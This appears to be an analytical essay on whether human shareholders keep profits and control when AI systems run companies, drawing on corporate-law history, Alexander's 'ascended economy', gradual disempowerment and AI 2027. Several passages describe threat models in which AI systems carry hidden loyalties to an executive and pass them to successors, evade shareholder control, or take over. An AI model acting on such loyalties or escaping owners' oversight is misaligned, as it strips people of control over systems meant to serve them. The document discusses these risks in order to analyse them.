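# Whether Human Shareholders Keep Control When AI Runs the Economy

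## What shareholders own and how they control a company

In many large companies, the shareholders who own the business do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which oversees the managers who do. Lawyers and economists have argued for about a century over how much control this leaves shareholders. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the argument because AI systems may come to do the work of directors, managers and all other workers while people still hold the shares.

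Writers on the subject describe three possible outcomes. In one, human shareholders do no work but still collect the profits and keep the final say over what companies do. In another, a small group holds nearly all the power, and everyone else has little, whether or not they own shares. In the third, people own the companies on paper, but the AI systems that run them ignore the owners. These are scenarios and arguments with no track record to check, because nobody has yet observed an economy run by AI.

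### What a share is

A share gives its owner cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are the claim to dividends, which are payments from the company's profits, and to what is left when the company is sold or wound up. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, which shareholders use mainly by voting on directors and major changes.

Shareholders have a claim only to the money left after a company has met its other obligations. Suppose a company takes in $10 million in a year and owes $7 million to workers and suppliers, $1 million to lenders and $500,000 in tax. The remaining $1.5 million is the shareholders' part. If sales fall by $1 million and the other bills stay the same, the shareholders bear the whole loss and their part drops to $500,000. They don't automatically receive this money, because the directors decide how much of the profit to pay out and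 how much to keep in the business.

A shareholder also doesn't own any of the company's property. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, by the economist Gardiner Means (1931), gives the example of Henry Ford, who could talk about "his" factories but legally owned none of them. They belonged to a corporation whose shares he and his family owned.

Directors choose the dividend, but shareholders' votes give them a reason to pay it. Economists worked out this explanation in the 1980s, according to *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025), a history of the field. Shareholders who band together, or a buyer who collects enough shares, can remove directors who keep the money. Lenders can similarly push a company that stops paying them into bankruptcy. On this account, investors receive income because they hold such power, and a claim to money is weak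 without it.

The same research explains why each share usually carries a vote. A small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything, so the shareholder would sell it for very little. If votes were sold separately, someone who wanted to run the company for private gain could buy them cheaply without buying the claims to profit. Tying votes to shares forces that person to pay for those claims too. Some companies have dual-class shares, where some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others.

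### From shareholders to directors to managers

Shareholders do not run the company. Delaware is a leading legal home for American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Every other US state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students. The board appoints the senior managers and leaves the daily work to them.

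Shareholders choose the directors. Directors in Delaware serve one-year terms by default, as a court there explained in *Roven v. Cotter*, a 1988 case about removing directors. A company can stagger its board so that only some seats come up each year, and a majority of shareholders may then need more than one annual meeting to take control of the board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, also describes major transactions that need shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval, which lets shareholders block these transactions but not order them.

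A majority of shareholders who want a factory closed generally cannot order anyone to close it. They can ask the board to do it and, if it refuses, elect directors who will. Those directors can instruct the managers or replace them. The shareholders therefore depend on both the directors and the managers to carry out their wishes.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Delaware law recognizes two, loyalty and care. The classic account, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932), lists three: a decent amount of attention to the business, fidelity to the company's interests, and reasonable prudence. It describes the case of George Jay Gould, who joined the board of a trust company in 1902 on the understanding that he need not attend meetings. The company collapsed within months. A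 shareholder sued him for the losses, and the court sent the case back for a finding on whether he had shown reasonable care.

These duties are most effective against theft and neglect. If a director secretly sells the company his own land at an inflated price, a court can undo the sale or make him pay. But under the business judgment rule, courts normally leave alone a decision made by an honest and careful board, even if most shareholders dislike it. A board can therefore meet all its duties and still not do what shareholders would prefer.

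Berle and Means also asked what shareholders would have left if they did not choose the managers and no court would enforce a duty towards them. The shareholders would then hold "a piece of paper" whose value depended entirely on the good nature, good faith or economic advantage of the people in charge. Berle and Means were writing about railways and oil companies, but this is a fair description of the shareholder's position in the most pessimistic AI scenarios.

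### The principal-agent problem

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Economists now call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to serve your interests. In a company, the shareholders are the principals and the managers are their agents.

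Ma and Shleifer sort the ways managers can fail shareholders into four types. Managers can be lazy, or they can spend company money on comforts for themselves, which economists call perquisites. They can build empires, since a bigger company brings them more power and often more pay. They can also divert company money to themselves.

Berle and Means worried most that the people who control a company would divert its money to themselves, and they used arithmetic to show why even a large shareholding does not prevent this. Suppose people who own 60 per cent of a company sell it some property and make $1 million at its expense. As shareholders they bear 60 per cent of the loss, or $600,000, so they still come out $400,000 ahead at the other shareholders' expense. With a 1 per cent stake they would bear only $10,000 and come out $990,000 ahead. Berle and Means concluded that only the law could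 protect the owners.

Forty-four years later, Jensen and Meckling (1976) were much more optimistic in *Theory of the Firm*. They called the losses from this conflict agency costs, and their formal model focused on managers' perks. They thought that no arrangement eliminates agency costs but that private ones keep them down: competition, performance-based pay, monitoring by lenders, and takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a majority of the shares and replaces the managers.

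The two pairs differ in large part because each had a different kind of misbehaviour in mind. Ma and Shleifer explain that a manager who wastes a dollar of company money on prestige might get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it, so even a modest shareholding can deter him. In their example, a chief executive's entire wealth is a 5 per cent stake in a $1 billion company. If he spends $100 million of the company's money on a project that returns nothing, he loses $5 million, a tenth of his wealth. But a manager who pockets a dollar gets the whole dollar, so stopping him takes the law or very expensive incentives. Ma and Shleifer conclude that owners need both kinds of protection.

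Managers have the most freedom when no shareholder owns a large stake. At the end of 1929 the biggest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the top twenty together held 2.7 per cent. According to Means, a small shareholder in such a company could either not vote or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee the managers had picked. In effect the managers chose the directors who would oversee them. Means classified 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies, holding 58 per cent of the group's wealth, as under this kind of management control. Groups owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies. He admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses.

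Historians have since questioned how typical this picture was. In *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed that literature and found much variety, but still thought the separation of ownership and control was the right reference point for American companies. It is a poorer guide elsewhere. Ma and Shleifer report that in most other countries with stock markets, a controlling shareholder dominates the company, and the main danger for outside investors is that this shareholder will strip the company at their expense.

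An AI system that runs a company would also be an agent. AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the degree to which a system does what the people it acts for want, which overlaps heavily with what economists want from a manager. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, thinks automation could reduce the agency problem. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down the right response to every surprise in advance. Where a machine can compute the decision, owners can set the rule instead. Duties of loyalty and care then matter less, and the manager becomes more like a trustee who keeps property safe.

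That seems right for a business with a narrow routine, but less convincing for an AI chief executive that has to judge rivals, regulators and rumours about a supplier. Such a system would be using the kind of discretion that the duties exist to constrain, and it might know far more about the company than any of its owners.

### Voice and exit

Unhappy shareholders can vote or speak up, or they can sell their shares. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit here also includes refusing to invest in the first place.

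Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The businesses with the most reason to complain had already moved their freight to the roads, so they no longer pressed the railways to improve. The railways' managers did not much mind the lost revenue because they had government subsidies.

Hirschman saw something similar on the stock market. In The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the journalist Justin Fox quotes him on the "Wall Street rule" that "if you do not like the management you should sell ...". The best-informed shareholders are the first to look for other investments, so bad managers may lose the people who could have argued with them.

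Selling shares also takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys them. It affects managers indirectly, through the share price. A lower price cuts their pay if they are paid in shares, makes it more expensive for the company to raise new money, and makes the company cheaper to take over. Takeover bidders can be a serious threat. According to a count that Ma and Shleifer cite, 143 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, lost their independence during the takeover boom of the 1980s.

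Shareholder voting is also complicated by how people invest. Many now hold shares through index funds, which own every company on a list rather than choosing among them, and big investors often consult proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote.

### Profit without control

Whether shareholders get a company's money is a separate question from whether anyone does what they want, and people who say that shareholders will "do fine" under AI often confuse the two. A very small company is enough to show the difference. Fagan imagines a newsletter business in which software collects the articles, sends them to subscribers and takes the payments with no human involved. Suppose the business has four owners with 25 shares each and makes a yearly profit of $200,000, and the owners decide that they no longer want it to carry gambling advertisements.

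Company law is supposed to make the company pay and obey its owners. If the company does so, each owner gets $50,000 and the advertisements stop.

If the company pays its shareholders but does not obey them, the $50,000 still arrives every year and the advertisements keep running, no matter how they vote. They may not notice for a long time, or may not care. Means compared this kind of split to a child who owns an inherited business while a guardian controls it.

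If the software neither pays its owners nor follows their instructions, it spends the $200,000 on more servers and keeps running the advertisements. Fagan describes a similar case, pointing out that if the record of ownership were lost, nothing would stop the software from publishing, collecting payments and carrying out its contracts.

In the last two cases, the four people are nominal owners, meaning they hold legal title to shares but cannot change what the company does. A nominal owner can be rich, and an owner who gets no dividend may still have control. If the four vote to put every dollar into growth instead of paying dividends, and could reverse that decision next year, they control the company.

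It is hard to say how long the middle case can last. If dividends depend on votes, as in Ma and Shleifer's account, then owners without control should expect the payments to stop eventually. Yet the small shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad had no practical say and still owned something of value. Courts would enforce some of their rights, a revolt or a takeover was always possible, and managers often wanted the prestige of running a profitable company. Ma and Shleifer find that insiders regularly take wealth from minority shareholders where the law protects investors badly. Owners can therefore keep their income after losing control only if something else sustains it, and a large part of the dispute is whether such supports would survive in an AI-run economy.

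A simple test of control is whether the company would change course if its owners wanted it to. The test only works for changes that the people or systems in charge would not make anyway. When a company already does what its owners like, observers can't tell from its behavior who is in control, and years can pass without a disagreement that would reveal it.

Standard Oil of Indiana had such a disagreement in 1929. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the votes and had largely controlled the company for years. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused. Stewart also denied him the use of the company's machinery for collecting proxies, won the backing of the whole board and sought the support of the 16,000 employees who held stock. The company then declared a 50 per cent stock dividend, at a time that suited Stewart. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers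 and wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense to himself. Four days before the vote, both sides claimed a majority. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all the votes outstanding, and Stewart lost his position.

Rockefeller passed the test, but someone with ten shares in the same company would have failed it alone, and Means wondered whether even another holder of 15 per cent could have passed without the Rockefeller name and money. He also found companies whose owners could not have changed the company's course even if they all agreed. One was the Pennroad Corporation. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad set it up and invited the railroad's shareholders to become its owners by supplying the capital, but they put its stock in a voting trust, an arrangement that gives all the votes to trustees.

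## The view that human owners keep the profits and the final say

Shareholders already make money from companies that other people run, and the most optimistic view is that AI will change little about this. An investor in a drug company may not know how its laboratories work, but she still gets her dividend, and the company mostly does things that make her richer. If AI systems take over the laboratories and later the chief executive's job, she will own the same fraction of the company as before. She might even do better, since a well-designed AI manager wouldn't spend her money on perks for itself.

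People who hold this view also doubt that owners would give up control by mistake. Directors and large shareholders tend to like power and protect it. Each would vote out of self-interest against a plan that left nobody able to overrule the company's AI systems, without having to coordinate with anyone. They could ask an AI adviser how a proposed change would affect their own position. A company might then hand all its daily decisions to machines while people spent the profits and kept the power to take those decisions back.

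### The battery company

One of the better arguments for this view comes from a story about owners disappearing, which the blogger Scott Alexander told in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He credited the philosopher Nick Land as an inspiration.

Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants technology to improve human life, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants that profit for some other purpose.

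The company then replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best ones. It replaces the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program for running businesses. Each change raises profits, so ordinary shareholders would approve it. At this stage they still own the company and receive its profits.

Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner, and the batteries go to new customers for use in trucks that carry raw materials. Finally, Alexander imagines the same thing happening everywhere, with algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that sell to other algorithm-run companies. Such an economy, which he calls "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", could build mines, railways and robot factories, and perhaps reach other planets.

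People were already discussing parts of this in 2016. Alexander mentions the DAO, a leaderless fund that invested money according to its members' votes, and imagines combining it with a program that picks investments by machine learning. People would send this fund their money and, with luck, get more back a couple of years later. It could undercut human fund managers because nobody would be charging large fees. Unlike the DAO's members, its investors would have no say in where the money went and would only collect the returns.

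### Stockholders of last resort

Alexander didn't think people would drop out of the economy so easily. He started from a time before there were any companies, when only people could invest in the first one. That company might later invest in others, which might invest in others again, but if you trace the ownership back far enough you always reach a person. He concluded that humans "should always be the stockholders of last resort", but added in brackets, "is this right?" He made a similar argument about customers. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones can sell to those companies, so all of them ultimately serve human wants.

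The argument about ownership works even if companies own shares in each other. Suppose two companies with no debts each have $100 million of machines, and each owns half of the other's shares. Each company is then worth $200 million, because it has $100 million of its own machines and a $100 million stake in the other company. People own the remaining half of each company, and their shares are worth $200 million in total. That equals the value of all the machines, so people have a claim to everything although they hold only half the shares.

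Human shareholders do not control everything when two companies run by AI systems own shares in each other. Suppose people have half the votes in each company, and the AI system that runs the other company casts the rest. If the two systems back each other's directors, the human shareholders cannot win a vote even when they all agree. A law could forbid companies to vote shares in each other, but someone would have to pass and enforce it.

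The argument also holds only as long as people keep their shares. People supplied the first money, but they can later sell their shares or lose them to creditors or governments. If another person buys the shares, people as a group still own them. But if AI systems can earn money and own property in their own name, they can buy the shares, and the ultimate owner is then an AI system.

### Loops, layers and endowments

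Alexander describes several ways people might still drop out of the economy. One is a pair of companies that need only each other. A robot company buys steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money or for cheap steel. A steel company buys mining robots and makes steel, which it sells for money or for cheap robots. The two could go on trading forever and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants. He thinks such a loop would have to start by accident, because companies form to meet a demand and there is no demand for this. As an example of an accident, he cites two bidding algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He says he doesn't know whether a whole economy could get stuck like that.

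The book is a weak precedent because raising a price uses up almost nothing, while a steel company needs ore, energy and land. The two companies would also still have shareholders, who would get nothing from a business that swaps steel for robots and would have every reason to shut it down. The loop could last only if shareholders had already lost the power to stop it, and the example doesn't explain how that would happen.

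His worry about long chains of ownership is more serious. A hundred layers of companies might separate a raw-materials business from the nearest human, each with slightly different aims from the one before. If every layer carried out 99 per cent of what the previous one wanted, the hundredth would carry out only about 37 per cent of the original wish. Those figures are illustrative, and in practice errors might cancel out or somebody might correct them. Alexander's own example is a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He isn't sure which human need this serves.

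A long chain of funds between an owner and a company threatens her control more than her income. Fees may reduce a dividend that passes through a hundred funds, but she can still spend what arrives. If she wants the company to leave a forest standing, however, she can vote only in the fund whose shares she holds. That fund's managers vote in the next fund, and so on, and someone at every step has to understand her wish and care about it.

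People might also create non-human owners on purpose. In Alexander's example, a rich philanthropist sets up an automated charity that supports research in mathematics. Human preferences might then guide 99.9 per cent of the economy, while a fixed preference for mathematics guides the other 0.1 per cent. He argues that such an entity would have influence only in proportion to its money, so the economy would still mostly serve people.

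But that proportion can change. Suppose all investments earn 10 per cent a year, people spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year, and the charity postpones its mathematics and spends nothing. Its share would grow from 0.1 per cent to half of all wealth in about 250 years. If it spent at the same rate as people, its share would stay at 0.1 per cent. The danger comes from a non-human owner that saves a larger fraction of its wealth than people do, and a small initial share only delays the danger.

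### What the argument proves

The argument about stockholders of last resort shows at most that people legally own everything. As long as courts and companies respect that ownership, this is a good reason to expect that people will receive the income too. The argument establishes very little about who has control, and Alexander doesn't claim otherwise.

He describes the benefits to owners cheerfully. An economy that grew much faster than the human population might have enough to spare to bring its customers glacier water from Pluto. But he also imagines an automated version of the taxi company Uber that takes payment in Bitcoin, pays anyone who supplies it with computing power, and perhaps sends a little profit to the programmer who wrote it. Nobody could shut the service down, even if a government arrested the programmer.

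In Alexander's most extreme case, a company's AI system tries to maximize shareholder value in a way that kills many of the shareholders, because nothing in its goal requires them to be alive. He thinks rules would be a poor defence. If Brazil banned companies from paving over the Amazon, a superintelligent company would look for a loophole and probably find one. In his view, the problem of regulating companies therefore eventually becomes the problem of alignment.

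Alexander didn't expect this future. He thought superintelligence would probably appear suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Three conditions for staying in charge

Owners need more than legal title to stay in charge, and what else they need came up in the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI replaces them, even if the machines never revolt. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). A commenter on his review disagreed, calling this a real problem but not an existential threat by itself, and named Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger as sharing that opinion.

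One argument that human owners would keep the profits and the final say depends on three conditions. First, AI systems must be honest enough that their makers can easily prevent serious lying and faked measurements. Some fraud would still happen, as it does in companies now, but other AI systems could police it. Second, countries must not give very productive AI systems human-like rights, especially the right to own property, until people are fairly confident that these systems share human values. An AI-run business could have the legal status of a company, but its surplus would belong to people. Third, there must be no war so desperate that states would risk destroying humanity to win it.

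Under these conditions, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could put them to other work. A rich shareholder could fund art, for example, much as one can today. The condition about property may also be easier to meet than it sounds, because businesses have little reason to campaign for AI property rights. An AI system that keeps its earnings costs its user more than one that works for nothing.

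Critics reply that knowing about a problem doesn't give owners the power to resist incentives. Many leaders of AI developers, for example, believe that advanced AI could be very dangerous, yet they keep building it and say that someone else will if they don't. A shareholder could be in the same position. If she learns that her company is doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals, and she has the votes to stop it and uses them, the rivals take its customers and the harm continues elsewhere. Critics add that an AI system doesn't need property rights if a person will lend it a name and a bank account.

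Mowshowitz gives the strongest version of this reply. He argues that every company that keeps people involved in its decisions will lose to one that doesn't, so owners will have to let their AI systems act freely in order to compete. "The AIs you own end up owning you," he writes. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, similarly told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed the goals of the people operating it.

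The shareholder who stops the harmful practice controls her company, even though it has lost business and the industry hasn't changed. The critics' example shows that control over one company can be expensive and achieve little, not that the company would disobey her. But if using her votes would always bankrupt the company, they would be worth almost nothing, so their value depends largely on how badly competition would hurt the company after such a decision.

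Owners could also lose their shares without anyone breaking the law. In another comment on Mowshowitz's review, one of the paper's authors compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely look after their interests, and some even own index funds. But the monkeys contribute little to the city's economy, while governments and companies keep taxing their land or bidding for it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The commenter admits that the story is complicated and may not match reality. The story also leaves out how well the index funds perform, and if they grew as fast as the city's rents, the monkeys could keep paying.

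Another reason loyal representatives might not be enough is that companies and states pursue goals of their own. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* makes this point about a world in which every person has a personally aligned AI system. Purely for illustration, it assigns people 60 per cent of the world's agency and companies and states 20 per cent each. The optimistic view treats a company as its shareholders' tool. If the company is better understood as a separate agent, a shareholder's AI adviser may end up bargaining with the company she owns.

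### Living off investments

The economist Robin Hanson also expects people to stay rich after machines take all the jobs. In his book *The Age of Em*, the machines are "ems", computer emulations of human brains. He said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that all humans would soon have to retire but would collectively be rich and get richer fast. Ems would earn barely enough to cover the cost of running them. He therefore advised making sure everyone has assets or insurance before this happens. After a conversation with Hanson, Bryan Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib that Hanson expects wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans to go on consuming well above that level. With wages that low, humans would have to fund the extra consumption largely from what they own.

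Hanson's retired humans would have their profits, but he doesn't argue that they would have the final say. When the host of Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* described humans in this future as an outmoded fringe group, Hanson supplied the word "marginalized". He also told MIT IDE that the age of ems might last only a year or two, and that he did not know what would follow. A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so that period would feel to it like a thousand years or more.

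### What has to be true

People keep both the profits and the final say only if the following premises hold. Some matter for control but not for income.

1. AI systems do what the people they act for want and don't deceive them. Owners could lose both income and control if this fails.
2. Owners, or people they trust, can find out what an AI-run company is doing and understand it in time to object. Dividends could arrive without this, but owners could not direct the company.
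3. Owners, or people who faithfully represent them, cast enough votes to replace the directors, and the directors can overrule the AI systems. This is the main source of owners' control.
4. Owners who can't win a vote can sell their shares or refuse to provide new money, and this hurts the company enough to change what it does. The view can do without this premise if voting works.
5. Competition leaves owners room to take money out or turn down a profitable plan without losing the business. Otherwise they may be rich on paper but unable to spend the money or use their votes.
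6. People stay at the end of the chain of ownership, and the returns go to them. AI systems don't keep what they earn or buy the companies for themselves.
7. Courts and governments continue to enforce owners' claims, even against very powerful AI-run companies and after the owners have no useful work to offer. Both income and control depend on this.

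## The view that a small group of people keeps control

A small group of people could keep control of AI-run companies, and so of the economy, while most shareholders had no say. A few hundred families might own nearly everything, or a dozen executives and officials might give the AI systems their orders.

This could happen through ordinary saving and investment, with nobody breaking a law or planning anything. Someone could also take control on purpose.

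### Why capital used to limit its own returns

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a large war intervenes. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

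In their account of the past, a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As owners add equipment, each extra piece earns less, while workers become scarcer relative to equipment and their wages rise. Suppose a town has 100 machines that each earn their owners $10 a day, or $1,000 in total. The owners double the number of machines but can't find more workers, so each machine now earns only $4 and the total falls to $800. An owner who bought many of the new machines may have gained, but the owners as a group have lost. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when they depend on each other this strongly. When they do, saving by the rich can't by itself make incomes more and more unequal.

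Piketty believed that machines had long been good enough substitutes for workers to escape this limit, but most of the evidence is against him. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarcer input. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, although one recent American measure reached 44 per cent.

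Full automation would remove the limit. Full automation here means that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that there are plenty of machines. People might still work, but a new robot would no longer need a worker to be useful. In the town, 200 robots could earn $10 a day each, or $2,000 in total, and the owners would have no reason to stop at 200. Capital and labour would then be gross substitutes, and the capital share would rise towards 100 per cent.

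The argument holds only if automation is nearly complete. If AI did most jobs but still depended on people for some important ones, demand for their labor would rise sharply, and workers might receive a larger share of national income than they do today.

### Who owns the capital now

If almost all income came from capital, incomes would be roughly as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It equals the average difference between what two randomly chosen people have (the same person can be chosen twice), divided by twice the average amount. In a group of ten where one person has all the money, the coefficient is 0.9.

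In the United States the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel found no direct estimate for shares, so they calculated one from 2023 figures, in which the richest 1 per cent of households held 54 per cent of the public stock that households owned and the poorest half held 1 per cent. The wealth figure is less certain. They first published 0.83, then lowered it to 0.75 after the report they had used went offline.

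If everyone's wealth were in one giant index fund, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the gains from automation would go mainly to people who own companies, and poorer people own different things from richer people. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a modest house near Kansas City would not be useful for automated production. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no stock in 2022.

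### Savers and private companies

Inequality would stabilize at a very high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel don't expect people to have the same saving rates or returns.

Heavy savers grow richer relative to everyone else, like the automated charity in Scott Alexander's example. Under full automation, their saving no longer pushes down returns or raises other people's wages. They don't have to be brilliant investors, since AI advisers could choose investments for everyone. However, a family that spent its whole fortune could never earn it back by working, so rich people may put their money in trusts that stop their heirs from spending it quickly.

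How much risk people take also matters. The Kelly rule says to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means taking enough risk to grow quickly but not enough to go broke. If everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed this rule would almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run.

The rich also have better investment opportunities. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. When Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025, an American could not hold the AI company xAI directly in a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

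One reason for the increase is that more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge. Large investors can pay experts to inspect it, but small ones can't, and the company can't publish the details without helping its rivals. Extreme inequality would make this worse, because companies go public partly to reach more investors, and few would do so if ordinary people had almost no money to invest.

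I expect the gap in returns to matter less than differences in saving, because private firms still hold a small part of corporate capital and public companies can own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. AI might also help outsiders value a company's technology, or make it easier to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept these points but doubt that the gap would disappear.

In this future, an ordinary shareholder's dividends could rise every year, and she could keep the same fraction of the votes in her company. But if companies she can't invest in grow much faster, her votes affect less and less of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, which means losing one's share of influence while staying rich. One small holding rarely decides a vote anyway, so the loss would mostly be to small shareholders' combined influence.

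### When money can buy talent

Established owners also currently struggle to buy talent, because exceptional people are rare and hard to recognize, and many care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far surpassed it. This difficulty gives newcomers with little capital a chance to overtake the rich.

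AI that replaces human labour could take this chance away. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explained why in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do it, and organizations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire can pay for more copies of a system that already does the job well, as long as there are enough chips to run them. The copies bring in money that pays for more copies.

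Investment funds might then start hundreds of companies without looking for human founders. People who already owned capital would be much harder to displace, and nobody else could work their way into the group.

For now, AI tools often help newcomers, since a small team can do more without hiring. The argument that a small group keeps control works only once AI replaces founders as well as staff. Even then, AI protects the rich as a class more than any particular rich person, because a rival billionaire can buy copies of the same AI.

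### Taking control on purpose

Anyone planning a coup today needs help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak the plan, and engineers can resign. Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden have argued that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that commands them doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. The danger to everyone else is that the systems may be perfectly aligned with this group.

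The group might start in government. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems that obey him personally, then use them to cancel elections. Or the group might start inside an AI company, where the chief executive could give the systems a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve him while they appear to serve customers. If those systems help build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on. Governments and other companies would then install the new systems without knowing about the loyalty.

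A small group wouldn't need many shares to keep control. Suppose a chief executive owns 1 per cent of an AI company whose systems are secretly loyal to him. The other shareholders elect a new board, which dismisses him. The vote is valid, but the systems keep working for him, so the shareholders have changed very little even after using all their control rights.

Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Auditors could search for hidden loyalties, and many people could be required to monitor the most powerful uses. Hadshar thinks such measures would help but told Qureshi they might only improve the chances of a different group. She also said she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at its level when they spoke.

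### A committee in charge of the AI systems

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, shows how a small group could gain control through a series of official decisions. OpenBrain, an American company, has the world's best AI systems. The government worries that the systems are unsafe and that the company is becoming too powerful. In October 2027, the government and the company respond by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The committee must decide whether to keep using a system that researchers suspect of working against them.

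The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI systems eventually take over. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain learns to build systems that obey the people in charge.

The President then uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five rival American companies. He has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives, some from the former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the President. Nobody can change the document that sets the AI systems' goals and rules without the whole committee's approval. Members can also read one another's conversations with the systems, so that nobody gets secret help in plotting against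 the rest.

Many shareholders profit as the stock market soars, and owners of the right AI investments pull far ahead of everyone else. Some billionaires become trillionaires, while a basic income supports people who have lost their jobs. But even the richest investor ranks below the few people who control the AI systems. The executives of the rival companies get concessions and a role in the project, but the story doesn't mention a vote by any company's shareholders.

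OpenBrain's shareholders might still elect its directors and receive dividends on very valuable shares. But if they elected new directors to change the AI systems' goals, those directors would need the committee's approval. The shareholders would therefore have no say over which goals the AI systems pursue, which is the company's most important decision.

The committee allows a mostly fair presidential election in 2028. Afterwards the committee may hand control to Congress, especially if some members object publicly to keeping it, or it may keep power indefinitely. The group behind the scenario presents both outcomes as plausible and doesn't recommend the path that leads to them. It has since called for a deal between the major powers under which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

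Owners could lose control without anyone taking their shares, because a government in an emergency might deal only with the executives. The story illustrates this possibility, but a story can't show how likely any of this is.

### Outgrown or bypassed

A small group could gain control gradually, as its wealth outgrows that of most other owners, or by seizing power regardless of who owns what. A shareholder with 60 per cent of a company's votes still gets her way if wealth simply concentrates, but she may be as powerless as someone with ten shares if a committee or a chief executive controls the AI systems. Large shareholders outside the group therefore have good reason to oppose a seizure, even if they're happy to see wealth concentrate.

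On the gradual route, the owners' income depends on courts continuing to protect property. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions like this unstated. After a seizure, the owners' income depends instead on the group in control, which can decide whether other people's shares continue to pay. The group may well let those shares pay, since dividends are a cheap way to keep people content.

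A huge fortune could also lead to a power grab. Its owner could pay for the AI systems used to seize power, and people who had lost their economic importance would find it harder to resist.

### Would voters take the money back?

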